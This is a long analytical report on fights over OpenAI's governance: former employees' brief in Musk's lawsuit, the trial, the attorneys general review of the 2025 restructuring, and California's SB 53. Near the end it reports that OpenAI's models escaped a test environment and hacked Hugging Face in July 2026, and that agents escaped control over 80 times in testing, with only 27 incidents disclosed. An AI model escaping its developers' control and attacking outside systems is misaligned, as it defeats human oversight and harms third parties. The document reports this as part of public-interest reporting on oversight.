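The brief's account of the incentives is reasonable. Even the directors of a public benefit corporation have to weigh shareholders' returns, and few decisions would hurt returns more than helping a competitor win. The brief is less convincing on how well the old structure would have worked. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safe enough to deserve help, so a reluctant board could always find a reason to keep competing. The board had also failed to keep Altman out after dismissing him in 2023, and ordering the whole company to stop competing would have been much harder.

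Two prominent former employees outside the twelve raised similar objections to the restructuring. Miles Brundage, who had led policy work at OpenAI, warned that the nonprofit was gradually losing control. Jan Leike, who had left for Anthropic, wrote that the plan was "not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI".

OpenAI told Goldman that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. It said it was adopting the same structure as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", and xAI. The comparison was awkward for Musk because, by OpenAI's account, his own company used the structure he was attacking OpenAI for choosing. OpenAI's statement was a weaker answer to the former employees. They had said the nonprofit would lose control, not that it would disappear, and they complained that OpenAI had promised them something different from an ordinary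 competitor.

### Todor Markov's declaration

Markov added a three-page declaration about Altman's honesty. He began with the dispute over non-disparagement agreements. Altman had denied knowing about their terms, but documents with his signature then came to light. Markov concluded that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about his involvement in the agreements.

Markov reasoned that if Altman had lied about the agreements, he was probably also misleading employees about whether OpenAI meant to keep to its Charter. Markov called the Charter "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent", and said it provided "no real check" on the company's growth or its pursuit of AGI. He wrote that the restructuring plan had convinced him further.

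Markov knew firsthand what Altman had told staff. His conclusion about the Charter is less well supported, because a chief executive might mislead people about exit contracts and still believe in the company's mission. The restructuring plan is better evidence for that conclusion, but it could also mean that OpenAI's leaders had believed in nonprofit control until they needed more money than it allowed them to raise.

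Markov had financial reasons to stay out of the case. He told Goldman that "a large fraction of my life's savings" was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. Blocking the restructuring might also have cost OpenAI some of its funding and reduced the value of his stake. This makes his accusations more credible, since people rarely invent accusations that could cost them their savings.

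By 2025, however, Markov worked for Anthropic, which competed with OpenAI for customers, investors and staff and stood to gain if OpenAI had trouble raising money. OpenAI pointed this out in its reply without naming him. Markov did not say how much OpenAI equity he held, and nobody reported whether he had a stake in Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell whether he had more to gain from OpenAI's success or Anthropic's. Neither interest affects whether Altman signed the documents, which people could check without relying on Markov.

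The Decoder described the brief as supporting Musk's lawsuit, but Markov said it had "nothing to do with Elon Musk". He wanted the nonprofit to keep control, no matter who was asking for it. The distinction is fair, but the former employees still took a risk by making their case in a competitor's lawsuit. OpenAI had countersued Musk that same week, accusing him of "bad-faith tactics", and anyone who helped his case could expect OpenAI's supporters to see them as part of it.

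### The conflict with the Right to Warn letter

The Right to Warn letter said in June 2024 that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not be enough to make AI companies accept effective oversight. In April 2025, four of its signatories joined the brief, which defended one such structure, the nonprofit's control of OpenAI.

The two views are compatible. The signatories had called such structures insufficient, but insufficient structures can still help, and after Newsom's veto and the end of Biden's executive order there was little else to rely on. Nonprofit control also gave state attorneys general grounds to supervise OpenAI.

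The filing itself contains a harder conflict. Markov said the Charter had been no real check on OpenAI, but the brief treated nonprofit control as what made the Charter's promises believable. If he was right, the former employees were asking to keep a structure that had already failed. The best reply is that the board still had the legal power to enforce the Charter, even if it had used that power badly. A later board might use it better, or a court might force the board to act, but neither could happen once the nonprofit had given the power away.

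The brief also departed from the campaign for external oversight. The former employees wanted a court to take seriously a commitment that OpenAI had written for itself, and neither Goldman nor The Decoder reported any call in the brief for outside testing, an auditor or a regulator. Keeping the nonprofit in control would not have made outsiders any more likely to find out if its directors approved a rushed launch.

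### Why the judge refused the brief

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, issued on 1 May 2025, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) refused the former employees permission to file their brief. She explained in a footnote that the brief "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to decide. Reports of the brief appeared when Lessig submitted it, and later accounts often repeat its accusations without mentioning that the court refused it.

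The judge was ruling on motions to dismiss. At this stage, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they add up to a valid legal claim. Evidence from outsiders has almost no role. If it supports an allegation, the judge is already assuming that allegation is true, and if it adds something new, the plaintiff has not alleged it.

Testimony from twelve former researchers could not have changed either of Gonzalez Rogers's rulings on Musk's contract claims. She disagreed with Musk that emails exchanged between 2015 and 2019 amounted to an express contract, meaning one stated in words, and dismissed that claim. She let him continue with a claim that the parties' conduct had created an implied contract because he had "adequately" alleged one, but she did not decide whether such a contract existed.

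Much of what the former employees said also concerned promises to people other than Musk, who had to show what OpenAI had promised him and how he had relied on it. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his false advertising claim partly because, by his own account, he had agreed to fund OpenAI in June 2015, six months before it published the statement he complained about. He had also helped write the statement. OpenAI's later statements to job applicants might show how its leaders understood the mission, but they would be only indirect evidence of a promise to Musk.

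The claim closest to the former employees' concerns was breach of charitable trust, the allegation that OpenAI had misused money given for a charitable purpose. Gonzalez Rogers had refused to dismiss that claim in March, so it was already going ahead when she considered the brief.

The judge had been more receptive to outside views a few months earlier, when Musk was seeking an injunction to stop the restructuring. The court accepted a brief from Encode, a group that campaigns on AI policy, which argued against the restructuring on similar grounds to the former employees. To decide on an injunction, a court considers how likely the plaintiff is to win, what harm might occur before the trial and where the public interest lies, and a campaign group can say something useful about the last two.

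Gonzalez Rogers did not compare the two briefs, so timing is only the most likely reason for the different results. The former employees might have done better if they had filed before March. Even then, they might not have changed the outcome, since Musk did not get his injunction even with Encode's brief.

The judge refused the brief because she did not find it helpful, and she did not rule on whether the former employees were right. The refusal was also not a sign that she favoured OpenAI, since in the same footnote she declined OpenAI's request to consider documents from a related state court case for the same reason. Musk's claims of fraud, unjust enrichment and implied contract survived. Four days later, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control. The brief may have added to the public pressure on the company, but it cannot have had any effect through a court ruling.

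### Rosie Campbell's testimony

In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers rejected a final attempt by OpenAI and Microsoft to avoid a trial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that she found the evidence unclear but would not throw out the charitable trust claim. OpenAI, which called the lawsuit "baseless", said it was focused on its foundation, "one of the best resourced nonprofits ever".

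The trial, usually called *Musk v. Altman*, began in late April. Gonzalez Rogers tried to keep it away from the broader dangers of AI, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk*). Former employees' evidence about safety was therefore relevant only if it helped show whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission.

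Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, one of the twelve former employees, to testify on 7 May. The court had refused the brief a year earlier, but it now heard some of the same kind of evidence under oath, and OpenAI's lawyers could question her.

According to a report in The Mendocino Voice (2026), Campbell said OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity had attracted her to the company. In 2024 she worked on its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. The team worried particularly about "concentrations of power", in which a few companies control most of the world's AI capability. She said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products while she was there.

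She also testified that two independent directors resigned after Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023, and that she was concerned their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience". At the end of 2024 she learned that OpenAI would dissolve her team. The Mendocino Voice reports that she was also told then that the Superalignment team would be dissolved, although OpenAI had already dissolved it in May. Staff could look for other jobs inside OpenAI, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about, and she left. She told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission without such work.

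Campbell's evidence supports the claim that OpenAI's priorities changed. It does not show that the company stopped working on safety, because closing a specialist team does not necessarily end all its work, and OpenAI had moved Superalignment's work into other research groups. She could say what she had seen in her own part of the company but was less well placed to judge the whole company.

OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous computing power, of the kind OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft. The question pointed to OpenAI's main defence, that raising money serves the mission because the mission requires AGI and AGI requires computers that only investors can pay for. Campbell agreed that commercial products needed the computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

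Whether she was right depends on what the mission requires. If OpenAI must build AGI itself, her answer is hard to defend. But the Charter's promise to help a safer rival implies that AGI could benefit humanity even if someone else builds it. On that reading, OpenAI could serve its mission by doing safety research and helping others, although a company that had fallen far behind might have little help to offer.

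The jury also saw part of a video deposition by Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman and then resigned. She said that OpenAI's structure was supposed to "resist pressure from investors", but that it worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. She and her colleagues had come to doubt "that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

McCauley's evidence helps explain why the 2024 letter's signatories had so little faith in company boards. A nonprofit board can have full legal control and still not know enough to use it. This weakens the former employees' case for nonprofit control as a safeguard in its own right and strengthens the case for an outside auditor, who could examine records without relying on the chief executive's account of them.

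David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk, told the jury that the nonprofit had given up significant value in a 2023 deal with Microsoft and in the 2025 restructuring, without properly checking what it got in return. He was relying on facts that Musk's lawyers had asked him to assume. One of OpenAI's lawyers replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. That is a strong answer to a complaint about money, but the twelve former employees had complained about control, which a nonprofit can lose however rich it is.

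### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026, the nine-member jury found after less than two hours of deliberation that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that he had missed a three-year time limit. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims.

OpenAI had argued in 2025 that Musk sued too late, because the time limit began to run when Altman told him about a for-profit entity in 2019. Gonzalez Rogers said then that she could not decide the question from the documents before her. After three weeks of trial testimony, she said that a substantial amount of evidence supported the jury's answer.

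The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and never reached Musk's accusations, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Both sides claimed more than the jury had found. Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and insisted there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the jurors had found the lawsuit to be an "after-the-fact contrivance".

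The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had made a binding promise to remain under nonprofit control, or whether it had broken one. The former employees' argument remains untested, because a court refused to consider it as evidence in 2025 and did not need to resolve the underlying dispute in 2026. The time limit applied to Musk's claims and has no bearing on whether OpenAI's directors owed a duty to the public.

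Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. On 15 June, The Next Web (2026) reported only that his legal team had said it would appeal, and no ruling on an appeal is publicly known. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thought findings of this kind were very rarely open to appeal, because a time limit is "usually a clear rule".

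## The appeal to state attorneys general over OpenAI's restructuring

In the same month that twelve former employees tried to file their brief in Musk's lawsuit, some of them also wrote to Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, and Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware. Both officials could intervene without a judge's permission. They supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit was a charity incorporated in Delaware and based in California.

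### Why the attorneys general could act

A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors for neglecting their duty, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or loosely defined to sue. State law gives much of the responsibility for enforcement to the attorney general. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case meant "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets, and this covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California.

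An attorney general needed only to argue that OpenAI's directors were failing the charity's purpose, while Musk had to prove that OpenAI had broken a promise to him. Musk asked the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta for "relator" status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf, but the office refused in April 2025.

Both officials had begun looking into OpenAI long before that. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Bonta said his investigation had lasted a year and a half in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), released in October of that year.

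### The plan of December 2024

OpenAI's 2019 structure capped investors' returns and assigned any profit above the cap to the nonprofit. On 27 December 2024, OpenAI proposed replacing this arrangement with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, which would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business" (OpenAI, 2024). Independent advisers would value the nonprofit's shares, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

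OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was to raise more money. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI, but by 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. It said investors now needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also objected that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The plan's critics thought the purpose of the structure was to keep investors' interests out of the board's decisions.

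The company's lawyers expanded on this in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta. They said many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of OpenAI's unusual structure. Meanwhile, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in a year and Google $75 billion. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI could not keep up, companies with no charitable mission would control AGI.

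This is a serious argument, because a charity that controls a failing AI company has little influence over how AGI turns out. It explains why OpenAI needed capital, but not why the nonprofit had to give up control to get it.

### The "Not for Private Gain" letter

In April 2025, opponents of the plan made that point to Bonta and Jennings in Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025). NBC DFW reported that they sent the letter to the two officials first and to OpenAI's board the following week.

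Ten of the more than 30 signatories had worked at OpenAI. Fortune counted nine, but the Associated Press counted nine besides Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser who helped organise the letter. Five of the ten had also joined the brief in Musk's case: Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry. The other five were Hedley, Scott Aaronson, Ryan Lowe, Nisan Stiennon and Anish Tondwalkar.

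The other signatories gave the letter much more legal and academic weight than the brief had. They included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and law professors from Harvard, Columbia and UCLA, among them Lawrence Lessig, who had filed the brief. Margaret Mitchell, who had testified at the 2024 Senate hearing, also signed.

The signatories' legal argument began with OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which give its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". They argued that building AGI was only one way to pursue that purpose. They cited *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case, for the rule that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance it. An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to that purpose is beyond the charity's legal powers. They said that giving up control of a leading AI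 company would be such a threat.

They argued that no sale price could compensate for the loss, because the nonprofit could not buy the same influence over AGI anywhere else. They compared the plan to a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. The comparison works only if OpenAI is likely to be among the first to build AGI. OpenAI could hardly dispute that, since its leaders were saying much the same to investors and the public.

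The signatories also warned Bonta and Jennings that the plan would weaken their own offices. While the nonprofit was in charge, the attorneys general could enforce its directors' duty to the public. Under the plan, only shareholders could sue over how the corporation balanced profit against its mission, and shareholders had financial reasons to push it towards profit.

They asked the attorneys general to get answers to 13 questions, such as why safeguards that Altman had praised to Congress in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024. They also wanted the officials to stop the restructuring and preserve nonprofit control, the profit cap and the Charter's promise to help a safer rival. They asked for the board to have its own staff and budget and a majority of directors with no financial interest in the business.

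### OpenAI changes its plan

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit would own a large share. Bret Taylor, who chaired the board, said the board made this decision after "hearing from civic leaders" and holding "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general's offices. Altman gave the same explanation in a letter to staff. Neither mentioned former employees or Musk's lawsuit.

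The signatories had argued that OpenAI could simplify its share structure without removing the nonprofit from control, and OpenAI's new plan proposed to do that. The plan also dropped the profit cap, which they had wanted to keep.

Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta their letter, responding to a separate 9 April petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. The lawyers complained that the petitioners wanted to block "a restructuring that is not being contemplated". That was true by 15 May, but the December plan was still OpenAI's stated plan when the petitioners wrote.

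The lawyers also quoted the former employees' brief, two weeks after the judge refused to accept it. They cited its description of nonprofit control as a "fundamental safeguard" to argue that the 2019 structure had served the mission well. The twelve former employees had made the same point to argue against dismantling that structure.

### The terms of October 2025

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, after Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object. Bonta's conditions are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed the day before, and Jennings published similar ones. The table shows what happened to the main safeguards the April signatories wanted to keep.

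| Safeguard | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | No, directors would balance the two | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit controls the business | No | It appoints the directors, can remove them and has a say over safety |
| Attorneys general can enforce the duty to the mission | No | Yes, through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed terms |
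| Profits above a cap go to the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No, it gets shares and a warrant instead |
| Promise to help a safer rival | Not mentioned | The corporation adopts the Charter |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Not mentioned | No |

The corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide "safety and security issues". In May, OpenAI's lawyers had told Bonta that directors would have to balance the mission against other interests, including those of shareholders. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or stop a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

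The signatories had wanted the mission to come first in every decision. Under the October terms, directors may not consider lost revenue when deciding whether to delay a launch for more tests, but the terms do not clearly stop them from doing so when deciding whether to lobby against a safety law. The limits of the committee's authority are also unclear, because the memorandum refers to a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI had not published when the restructuring closed.

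Only the nonprofit can appoint the corporation's directors. It can also remove them, but two-thirds of the shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. A majority of the directors must be independent, meaning they are not managers and have no interest that could compromise their judgement. The board itself decides who meets that test.

The weakest point is that the two boards have nearly the same members. When the restructuring closed, every director of the nonprofit except Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, also sat on the corporation's board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The terms required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. Directors who sit on both boards would still be supervising themselves, though they must take annual training on their separate duties.

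The signatories had also asked for staff and a budget for the board. The memorandum gives the nonprofit a right to use the corporation's technology and employees when it reasonably needs them, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. It does not guarantee the safety committee its own staff, although OpenAI Report Card, a website critical of the company, later said it did.

The nonprofit must give Bonta's office 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission, a cut in its own power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The office can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. Bonta has time to object but no veto, so he might still have to go to court. The notice requirement partly addresses the signatories' fear that the attorneys general would lose their power over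 OpenAI, because it gives them warning before the nonprofit gives up more of its own power.

Senior executives must be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. The corporation must also publish a report on its mission at least annually. The signatories had asked the officials to oversee the changes themselves or appoint an independent body to do so, and they got a limited form of the first option.

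This is external oversight because OpenAI does not control an attorney general, but it is weaker than the audits Helen Toner had proposed to the Senate. The memorandum does not give Bonta's staff the right to test a model or inspect safety records whenever they choose, and Bonta relied on what OpenAI had told him when he agreed to the restructuring.

The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the corporation, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. In exchange, it lost its claim to all profits above the caps. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was a good deal because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps or the full terms of the warrant. The warrant gives the Foundation a financial reason to favour rapid growth, although its safety committee may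 need to slow a product down.

### What the signatories and other critics thought

That November, in Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Hedley and three other campaigners called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original plan but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". They were most pleased with the rule on safety decisions and most disappointed that the nonprofit would no longer govern AGI. They also pointed out that the corporation's certificate of incorporation leaves out the promise to help a safer rival, so the promise may not be legally binding.

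They slightly overstated what the negotiations had achieved by writing that, in December 2024, OpenAI had not committed to making its mission the corporation's public benefit. OpenAI had said in its announcement that month that it would.

They thought the attorneys general had lost some legal authority, because attorneys general supervise charities and the charity now controlled less of the business. But they thought the attorneys general might supervise OpenAI more closely in practice, since regular meetings and specific promises are easier to enforce than a general duty to humanity.

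Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board dismissed Altman in 2023, which is a possible counterexample, but his return within days lends some support to Weissman's point.

### Who changed OpenAI's mind

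According to the documents, OpenAI changed its plan mostly because of the attorneys general. Jennings's office said the change followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI agreed that its talks with them had mattered, and in October Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company had made "several changes as a result of those discussions". Both sides had reasons to present the outcome this way. The officials wanted credit for a tough negotiation, and OpenAI preferred to be seen as cooperating with regulators rather than giving in to critics. But their accounts agree, and the attorneys general could have gone to court to block the deal.

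It is less clear whom OpenAI meant by "civic leaders". Its lawyers used the phrase in their 15 May letter for the nonprofit and labour leaders behind the other petition. The phrase could also include the charities and campaign groups that signed the "Not for Private Gain" letter, but it is an odd description of former employees.

The timing does not show whether the letter led OpenAI to change its plan. The change came within weeks of the letter and four days after the judge refused the former employees' brief. By then both attorneys general had been investigating for months, and the 9 April petitioners had made similar demands. Musk's claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust was also heading for trial, where a plan to end nonprofit control would have been awkward to defend. Any of these pressures could have contributed.

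The October terms resemble the letter in several places, most clearly on the Charter. The twelve had made the Charter central to their brief, and the April signatories had asked the officials to preserve its promise to help a safer rival. A lawyer in Jennings's office later told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got", and Hedley and the other campaigners quoted the interview. But anyone reviewing OpenAI's mission would have read the Charter, so this resemblance is weak evidence that the letter influenced the terms.

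If the letter had an effect, it most likely made the December plan harder for Bonta and Jennings to approve. It gave them a legal argument against the plan, endorsed by prominent professors, and the support of people who knew the company from the inside. Neither official has publicly said that the letter made a difference.

### The terms in 2026

Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026 as the second director to serve only the nonprofit, about six weeks before OpenAI's one-year deadline. OpenAI Report Card called this the bare minimum, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards. But OpenAI had originally said that an existing director would leave the company's board, and Christiano's appointment was closer to what Hedley and the other campaigners had hoped for, a new director with relevant expertise.

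The rules on conflicts of interest have caused more trouble. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, about two months after signing the memorandum OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes. OpenAI had listed D'Angelo as independent. His stake illustrates why the campaigners disliked letting the board judge its own independence, though it does not show that he took part in the decision or acted improperly. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of advocacy groups, had asked Bonta to investigate the contract.

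In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Much of the attention in October 2025 had gone to the safety committee's power to stop a release, but OpenAI was still testing these experimental models. The committee was also supposed to oversee safety and security during development, so the failure fell within its responsibilities.

Bonta opened an investigation in September, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th. On 16 November he sued both the Foundation and the corporation under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, rather than under his authority over charities. He is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

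In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If so, the regular meetings OpenAI had agreed to a year earlier had not given him the information he needed. He did learn that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

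In the complaint, Attorney General Bonta also quotes a warning by "current and former employees of OpenAI" as part of his case against the company. They warned that people could soon lose control of AI irreversibly. Bonta does not name them in that passage, and the warning is not about the restructuring.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. In a statement, he said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, and would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

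## What later laws took up and what they left out

When Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, he relied on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. By then three states had laws written for frontier AI companies: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315. All three require the largest companies to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents. They differ more on two of the former employees' main demands, whistleblower protection and mandatory outside checks.

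### The California working group

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy on 17 June 2025. They did not endorse a particular bill, but Wiener then rewrote SB 53 to follow many of their recommendations.

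The group agreed with the Right to Warn letter that protecting whistleblowers only when they report lawbreaking was not enough. It suggested that legislators consider protecting a wider range of good-faith reports. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, the group wanted the protection to cover contractors and third parties as well as all employees.

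The group also argued for outside checks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the argument at length in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on 16 July. The group said that making companies publish what they know is not enough, because the companies do not fully understand the technology themselves. It added that thousands of outsiders were willing to look for risks, far more than a company could hire, and that they would bring more varied backgrounds and have no commercial ties to the developer.

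This is mainly an argument for third-party testing, which would not reveal whether executives had overruled the safety team. The group came closer to recommending audits when it said outside verification would let companies show they were following good practice. Commenters on its draft in March 2025 had warned that the field lacked standards and that evaluators struggled to get access to the models.

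### Who may report what under SB 53

SB 53 began in early 2025 as a whistleblower bill that also included a plan for a public computing cluster. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee argued in *SB 53* (2025), their analysis for a hearing on 8 April, that most government bodies could not evaluate AI models without information from insiders. They called whistleblowers "the last line of defense" when companies put growth ahead of public welfare.

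Three campaign groups sponsored the bill: Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. They told the committee that broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements could stop employees from reporting safety concerns to the government. OpenAI's exit agreements had made this problem widely known a year earlier, but neither the staff nor the sponsors, in their letter, mentioned those agreements or named a former employee.

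The Senate passed this version by 37 votes to none. The final law protects an employee who reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk
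- the company has broken SB 53's own rules

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

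SB 53 closes part of the gap that the 2024 signatories complained about. It requires large companies to follow their own published safety rules, so a company that cuts a promised test short breaks the law. An employee who reports this to the attorney general may have legal protection, even if no other law required the test.

SB 53 also limits its coverage to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The July version would have covered employees generally, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risks. It would also have barred companies from using contracts to silence the outside firms that helped them with those risks.

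The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in a second analysis, also called *SB 53* and written for a hearing on 11 September, that recent amendments had removed contractors from the bill's protections. As a result, the law does not protect outside red-teamers or auditors, including testers in the position of METR, which had examined GPT-4 under a non-disclosure agreement.

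SB 53 would probably protect an engineer who reported security gaps like those William Saunders described at OpenAI, if the engineer's job included assessing such risks. It probably would not protect a colleague who built products and noticed the same gaps.

If somebody stole a model, the company would not necessarily have to report the theft to the state as a critical safety incident. In July the bill's definition of such an incident included any unauthorised access to a model's weights, but in September legislators narrowed it to access that results in death or bodily injury.

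The law also does not protect employees who warn the public. In *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative had asked for this protection in urgent cases or where the authorities failed to act, citing the "right to warn" as a precedent. SB 53 bans contracts that block the reports it protects, but it does not stop a company from asking departing staff to promise not to criticise it in the press.

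Employees of large companies get an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. This meets part of the 2024 letter's second principle, but the signatories also wanted the channel to reach regulators and an independent organisation.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups thought SB 53 went too far. They argued that existing law already covered AI and set a clear standard by protecting reports of illegal acts. They were right that this standard was clear, but it did not help people who reported dangers that broke no law.

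Other critics found the law too weak. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objected to the narrow list of covered employees and the lack of compensatory and punitive damages. An employee who has lost a well-paid job may hesitate to sue if winning brings no compensation.

It is also unclear which companies the law covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) reported that, as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known "frontier developers", companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Of the two, only OpenAI was known to have more than $500 million in annual revenue, the level above which the law's heavier duties apply. Other companies may well have passed the computing threshold without disclosing it. Their employees would then be protected but might not know it.

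### How SB 53 lost its audit

At the hearing on 16 July 2025, Wiener agreed to add a yearly third-party audit, starting in 2030. The Assembly committee's staff compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. They chose the late date because few firms could yet carry out such audits, and they hoped a legal requirement would help create an auditing industry.

Under the clause, quoted in the July analysis, the auditor would report whether the company had substantially followed its safety rules and whether any rule was too vague to check. The company would have to hand over everything it had produced to comply with the law and anything else reasonably necessary. The audit team would need an expert in corporate compliance and one in AI model safety.

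The public would have learned much less under the July clause than under SB 1047, which required companies to publish a redacted audit report. Under the clause, the auditor would have sent the attorney general a summary exempt from public records requests, and the attorney general would have published only anonymised, aggregate information about the audits. A reader might have learned that some companies had broken their own rules, but not which ones.

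The bill still contained the requirement when the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations analysed it in *SB 53* (2025) for a hearing on 20 August. Legislators removed the requirement on 5 September. According to the privacy committee's September analysis, this and several other changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". The analysis also lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

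The analysis does not identify who had objected to the audit. The business groups' letters quoted in July were about a version without one, so they don't show who objected either. The change received little public discussion. Staff noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the September hearing allowed two witnesses on each side, for two minutes each.

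Anthropic supported SB 53 in September but was not on the July list of supporters. Its letter to the committee seems to be about the weakened version, because it describes confidential reports on the risks of models used inside a company, which the bill had previously required companies to publish. Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. This praise shows what Anthropic was willing to endorse, but not that it had asked legislators to remove the audit requirement.

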